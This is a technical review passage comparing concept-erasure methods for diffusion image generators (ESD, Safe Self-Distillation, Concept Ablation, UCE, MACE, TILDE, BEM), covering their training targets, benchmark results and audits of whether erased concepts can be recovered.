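These image generators are diffusion models, which learn to produce pictures by removing noise. During training, the developer adds random noise to a picture, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and, at each of many steps, predicts the noise and removes part of it. The prompt influences each prediction through cross-attention layers, which let every region of the picture use the words of the prompt. The developer sometimes replaces the caption with an empty one during training, so the same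 network can also predict noise without a prompt. Many erasure methods compare the predictions made with and without a prompt.

### Is Erased Stable Diffusion suppression?

Rohit Gandikota and three colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, call it direct suppression, while *CRCE* (2025) calls it self-distillation. The formula for its target, which Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write out, explains why both labels exist:

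ε_target = ε*(z) − s · [ ε*(z, c) − ε*(z) ]

z is a noisy picture, and c is a prompt that names the concept. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise ε*, with or without the prompt. The difference in brackets is the prompt's influence. ESD subtracts this influence instead of adding it, and s sets how strongly. The student starts as a copy of the original and learns to predict ε_target whenever it is given c.

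ESD therefore pushes the model away from the concept, but towards a fixed target that comes from a modified version of the same model. That makes it self-distillation, with the same construction as UNDIAL and ELM. The resemblance to ELM, which Gandikota also helped to design, goes further. Subtracting one noise prediction from another corresponds to dividing probabilities, so ESD's target describes the distribution

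p_target(z) ∝ p(z) · [ p(z) / p(z | c) ]^s

ELM multiplies the original model's probabilities by the ratio of a novice's probability to an expert's. In ESD, the model without a prompt serves as the novice. ESD was also partly on-policy from the start, because the student generates the noisy pictures it trains on. *FlowErase-OPD*, a paper from August 2026, applies on-policy distillation to newer image generators.

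Reversing a prompt's influence doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for turning the erased concept into something completely unrelated. Two other methods from 2023 use a more natural target.

Kim and colleagues' Safe Self-Distillation trains the model to make the same prediction when given the erased words as it makes with no prompt, so that it ignores those words. The model being trained tended to lose image quality, so Kim and colleagues used a slowly moving average of its weights as the final model. In a test with 5,000 pictures of people, a detector found nudity in 74% of pictures from the original model, 14% after the better of two versions of ESD and under 2% after Safe Self-Distillation.

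In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues mapped the target to a broader anchor concept. To erase Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity, they had the original model generate 1,000 pictures from prompts about cats. They then trained the student to predict, for "Grumpy Cat", the noise it would predict for "cat". Kim and colleagues object that some concepts, such as "violence", have no obvious anchor.

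Suppose the original model's prediction at one point in a noisy picture has two components. The prediction is (1, 0) without a prompt, (2, 0) for "painting" and (3, 1) for "Van Gogh painting". The table shows what each method would teach the student to predict for "Van Gogh painting".

| Method | Target | Value in the example | Distance from the original prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, s = 1 | Unprompted prediction with the prompt's influence reversed | (−1, −1) | 4.5 |
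| Safe Self-Distillation | Unprompted prediction | (1, 0) | 2.2 |
| Concept Ablation | Prediction for the anchor, "painting" | (2, 0) | 1.4 |

Kumari and colleagues also tried a method much closer to gradient ascent, which raised the model's ordinary training loss on pictures of the target, up to a cap, while penalising changes to the weights. It damaged closely related concepts more than their own method did. Because the loss was capped, a runaway loss can't fully explain the damage. As with language models, the training signal did not specify a usable replacement for the target.

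### Rewriting the layers that read the prompt

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and MACE fit neither family neatly, because they calculate new cross-attention weights directly. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) gives the basic calculation behind such edits as

min over W of Σ ‖W·c_i − v_i‖² + λ·‖W − W_old‖²

Here c_i is the vector for the text to erase, v_i is the output the layer should produce instead, and λ sets the penalty for changing the old weights. Matrix algebra gives the best W in one step. According to *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), an edit takes less than a minute. UCE also includes terms for concepts to preserve. MACE first trains a small adapter for each concept, then merges the adapters with a similar calculation, which lets it erase up to 100 concepts at once.

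A layer with a single weight shows how such an edit can affect related concepts. If the old weight is 2, the target's text vector is 1, the desired output is 0 and λ is 0.5, the best new weight is 0.67. The output for the target then falls from 2 to 0.67. A related concept with a text vector of 0.9 uses the same weight, so its output also falls, from 1.8 to 0.6. Adding the related concept to the calculation would protect it but weaken the erasure.

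### TILDE's target distribution

George and colleagues start by defining what the model should draw after erasure. Among all distributions that show the concept rarely enough, they choose the one closest to the original model's, measured by KL divergence. For a prompt y and a picture x, the solution has the form

p_target(x | y) ∝ p_original(x | y) · exp(−E(x))

E is the "forget energy", which is high for pictures that show the concept. Suppose that for the prompt "a yellow cartoon animal", the original model draws Pikachu 60% of the time, a duck 30% and a dog 10%. If Pikachu has an energy of 4 and the others have 0, Pikachu falls to about 3%, while the duck rises to 73% and the dog to 24%, so the duck is still three times as likely as the dog.

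This applies UNDIAL's arithmetic to whole pictures. The energy depends on what the picture shows, so nobody has to specify which word to penalise. However, a prompt that names the target needs a much larger penalty. If 99.9% of pictures for "a photo of Pikachu" show Pikachu, an energy of 4 reduces that share only to 95%, while an energy of 10 reduces it to about 4%.

TILDE measures the energy with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a description. If s(x) is the picture's average similarity to a few descriptions of the concept, then

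E(x) = 0 if s(x) ≤ τ, and λ · (exp(α·(s(x) − τ)) − 1) otherwise

where λ and α set how large the penalty is and how steeply it rises. The threshold τ, which George and colleagues set to 0.22 for Pikachu, is essential because almost any picture has some similarity to almost any description. Without it, the penalty affected every picture. Accuracy on related concepts fell from 0.76 to 0.08, and accuracy on general pictures fell from 0.88 to 0.49.

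No existing model samples from this target distribution, so TILDE has no teacher to copy. Instead, the student generates pictures and learns a correction to the original model's predictions. At each step, it estimates the finished picture. If the estimate is above the threshold, the energy pushes the prediction away from the concept. Otherwise, the loss favours the original prediction. The training aims to make the student sample from the target distribution. When George and colleagues instead rewarded the model only for avoiding Pikachu, it avoided him just as well, but accuracy on general pictures fell to 0.33.

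The methods were tested on Stable Diffusion v1.5. For each category, the table gives scores for erasure, accuracy on related concepts and accuracy on general pictures. Higher is better for all three. A separate vision-language model judged the pictures. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the others.

| Category and score | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE | Concept Ablation | MACE | TILDE |
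|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: erasure | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Objects: related | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Objects: general | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Characters and celebrities: erasure | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Characters and celebrities: related | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Characters and celebrities: general | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
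| Styles: erasure | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Styles: related | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Styles: general | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.84 |

TILDE did best overall, but Concept Ablation came close on characters and styles. Concept Ablation also preserved general pictures at least as well as TILDE in every category. TILDE's clearest advantage was in erasing objects, though it kept less of the related concepts there than Concept Ablation. Adding prompts about related concepts to TILDE's training raised related accuracy from 0.76 to 0.84 in the Pikachu test without weakening erasure.

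### Why MACE and ESD trade places

When erasing styles, MACE removed everything it targeted but also destroyed related concepts, while ESD-u removed only about half and preserved most related concepts. George and colleagues describe this as the difference between hard erasure and softer suppression. MACE rewrites cross-attention weights that process every prompt, so a strong edit to the effect of "Monet" can also change the effects of other words. ESD changes the model's predictions through gradual training, which may stop before the style is fully removed.

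The results reverse on objects, where ESD erased more than MACE and did more damage to related concepts. This explanation therefore doesn't describe a fixed property of the two methods. In both categories, the method that erased more also did more damage, so part of the difference probably comes from how far each method changed the model.

MACE's perfect score on styles also means little. With general accuracy at 0.01, the model could hardly draw anything a prompt asked for, including Van Gogh's style. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, got the opposite result when they erased five artists from a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL. MACE barely changed that model. It lowered the pictures' similarity to the erased styles from 31.5 to 30.3, and their match to unrelated captions from 31.7 to 31.4. The base model, the number of artists and the settings could all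 have contributed to the difference.

A third comparison fits the trade-off better. In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and counted the exposed body parts in its pictures. They also measured how much its pictures for ordinary captions differed from the original model's, using a score called FID (lower means less difference).

| Method | Exposed body parts | Drift on ordinary captions (FID) |
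|---|---|---|
| Original model | 612 | – |
| ESD-x | 274 | 15.4 |
| ESD-u | 113 | 20.5 |
| MACE | 100 | 27.3 |
| UCE | 130 | 72.0 |

Among ESD-x, ESD-u and MACE, the methods that erased more also drifted more. UCE drifted far more than the others but didn't erase the most, so more drift doesn't always come with more erasure. It is also unclear which version of ESD works better, because Kim and colleagues found that ESD-x removed much more nudity than ESD-u, while Wu and colleagues found the reverse.

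### Learning how to measure the student's error

Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching. They predict a velocity, the direction in which a noisy picture should move, instead of the noise itself. Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEM*, a paper from October, give one formula that covers several earlier targets:

u_target = u_anchor + s · (u_anchor − u_concept)

Here u_anchor and u_concept are the velocities the frozen teacher predicts for the anchor prompt and the concept prompt. The formula gives ESD's target when the anchor prompt is empty and s is above zero, and Concept Ablation's target when s = 0.

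Earlier methods that train the student to match such a target use the squared distance, which treats errors in every direction alike. But only one direction separates the concept from its anchor. An error along that direction leaves some of the concept in place, while an error across it changes the picture without helping to erase anything. BEM therefore learns the distance, choosing it from a family called Bregman divergences:

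D(u, v) = φ(u) − φ(v) − ⟨∇φ(v), u − v⟩

Each bowl-shaped function φ gives a different member of the family, such as the squared distance or KL divergence. Suppose the student's error has length 1 along the concept direction and length 1 across it. Under the squared distance, each part contributes half the loss. If the distance instead weights the concept direction four times as heavily, the error along it contributes 80% of the loss, so training corrects that part first.

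Any of these distances is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice of distance wouldn't matter if the student could always do so. But BEM trains a small adapter for a short time, and the adapter can't match the target everywhere. Training alternates between updating the student with the current distance and adjusting the distance according to how well the student erases the concept and preserves pictures for the anchor prompt.

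Leghettas and Püschel compared BEM with GEM, a 2026 method whose loss pulls the student towards the teacher's safe velocity and pushes it away from the unsafe one. BEM erased significantly more on six of thirteen benchmarks and significantly less on one. On prompts about gore, 14% of BEM's pictures were still unsafe, compared with 54% of GEM's. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning the distance, because BEM also drops GEM's push away from the concept.

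Preserving related people was harder. When GEM was used to erase Albert Einstein from FLUX, a classifier still recognised him in 10% of pictures, compared with none after BEM. But in pictures that should have shown Nelson Mandela, it recognised him 81% of the time after GEM and only 21% after BEM. Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton were almost unaffected. Leghettas and Püschel suggest that complete erasure removed facial features that Einstein shares with Mandela. Their measure of preservation covered only the anchor prompt, so nothing in training protected Mandela directly. BEM also took longer, averaging 77 minutes to erase a person or character and taking 211 minutes to erase nudity, compared with 4 minutes for GEM.

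### Traces left after erasure

A model may stop drawing a golf ball on request and still be able to draw one. Deng and colleagues tested for this with an audit that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2024. The original model draws the concept, the tester partly covers the picture with noise, and the model with the concept erased removes the noise without any prompt. A classifier then scores the result from 0 to 1 by how confidently it recognises the concept.

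In an experiment on erasing golf balls from Stable Diffusion v1.5, methods designed to resist adversarial prompts often blocked those prompts but left the concept recoverable. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the methods acting on the cross-attention weights, which process the prompt and make up only 2.2% of the model's main network. Changing these weights can break the link between the words and the picture while leaving the rest of the network able to draw the concept.

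In a larger test, they erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion XL. ESD scored 0.85 in the audit and MACE scored 0.74, but this is weaker evidence of hidden traces because both edited models still often drew the objects. When prompts named the erased objects, a classifier recognised them in 78% of ESD's pictures and 64% of MACE's, compared with 87% of the original model's.

The audit also needs a baseline score from a model that has never seen a golf ball, which Deng and colleagues do not report. A partly noised picture of a golf ball still contains some of the ball's shape and colour, so even that model might restore something recognisable. Their second audit score is hard to interpret because they define it as similarity to the original picture but treat a higher value as better erasure.

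The paper's own method, AVCE, changes both the cross-attention layers and the self-attention layers, which relate different parts of the picture to one another. It first edits the weights directly, then trains the student so that its prediction for the concept matches the frozen original's unprompted prediction, much as Safe Self-Distillation does. AVCE lowered recognition of the ten objects to 8% and the audit score to 0.18. However, its training also uses signals modelled on the audit, so the audit isn't a fully independent test of it.

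Leghettas and Püschel warn that adversarial prompts and further fine-tuning can both bring back erased concepts. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) also describe leading methods as vulnerable to adversarial prompts and prone to degrading pictures of harmless concepts.

### Which language-model findings carry over?

The argument for a well-chosen training target also applies to image generators. Concept Ablation and TILDE both train the model towards images that the original could plausibly produce, and both preserved general ability well. Raising the loss on the unwanted concept, or rewarding its absence, did more damage. Closely related concepts are also hard to protect in image generators. Erasing Einstein made images of Mandela worse, much as erasing the Challenger disaster from language models damaged their knowledge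 of earlier shuttle flights. Adding related examples to training helped in both cases.

The comparison between suppression and self-distillation applies less neatly to image generators, because ESD, Safe Self-Distillation and Concept Ablation all train a student on a modified version of its own predictions, while UCE calculates its edit directly. Comparing ESD with TILDE therefore mostly shows the effect of different targets and training procedures. Of these tests, Kumari and colleagues' experiment with raising the loss comes closest to comparing the two families directly.

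An image generator also has no obvious equivalent of "I don't know". A language model can learn to refuse a question about Hogwarts, but these methods train the generator to draw something else. The substitute is often harmless, such as an ordinary cat instead of Grumpy Cat, so the objection to confident falsehoods is weaker here, except perhaps for pictures of real people.

There is much less evidence on relearning for image generators. Deng and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would recover what AVCE had erased, and an audit with fixed weights can't show how quickly a concept would return. Unlike UNDO for language models, none of the image methods described here distils into damaged or fresh weights. ESD, Concept Ablation and AVCE start from the original weights, while TILDE and BEM train adapters on top of them. The language-model results suggest that the resulting image models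 would relearn erased concepts quickly, but testing this would require an image oracle, such as a small diffusion model trained without one kind of object.
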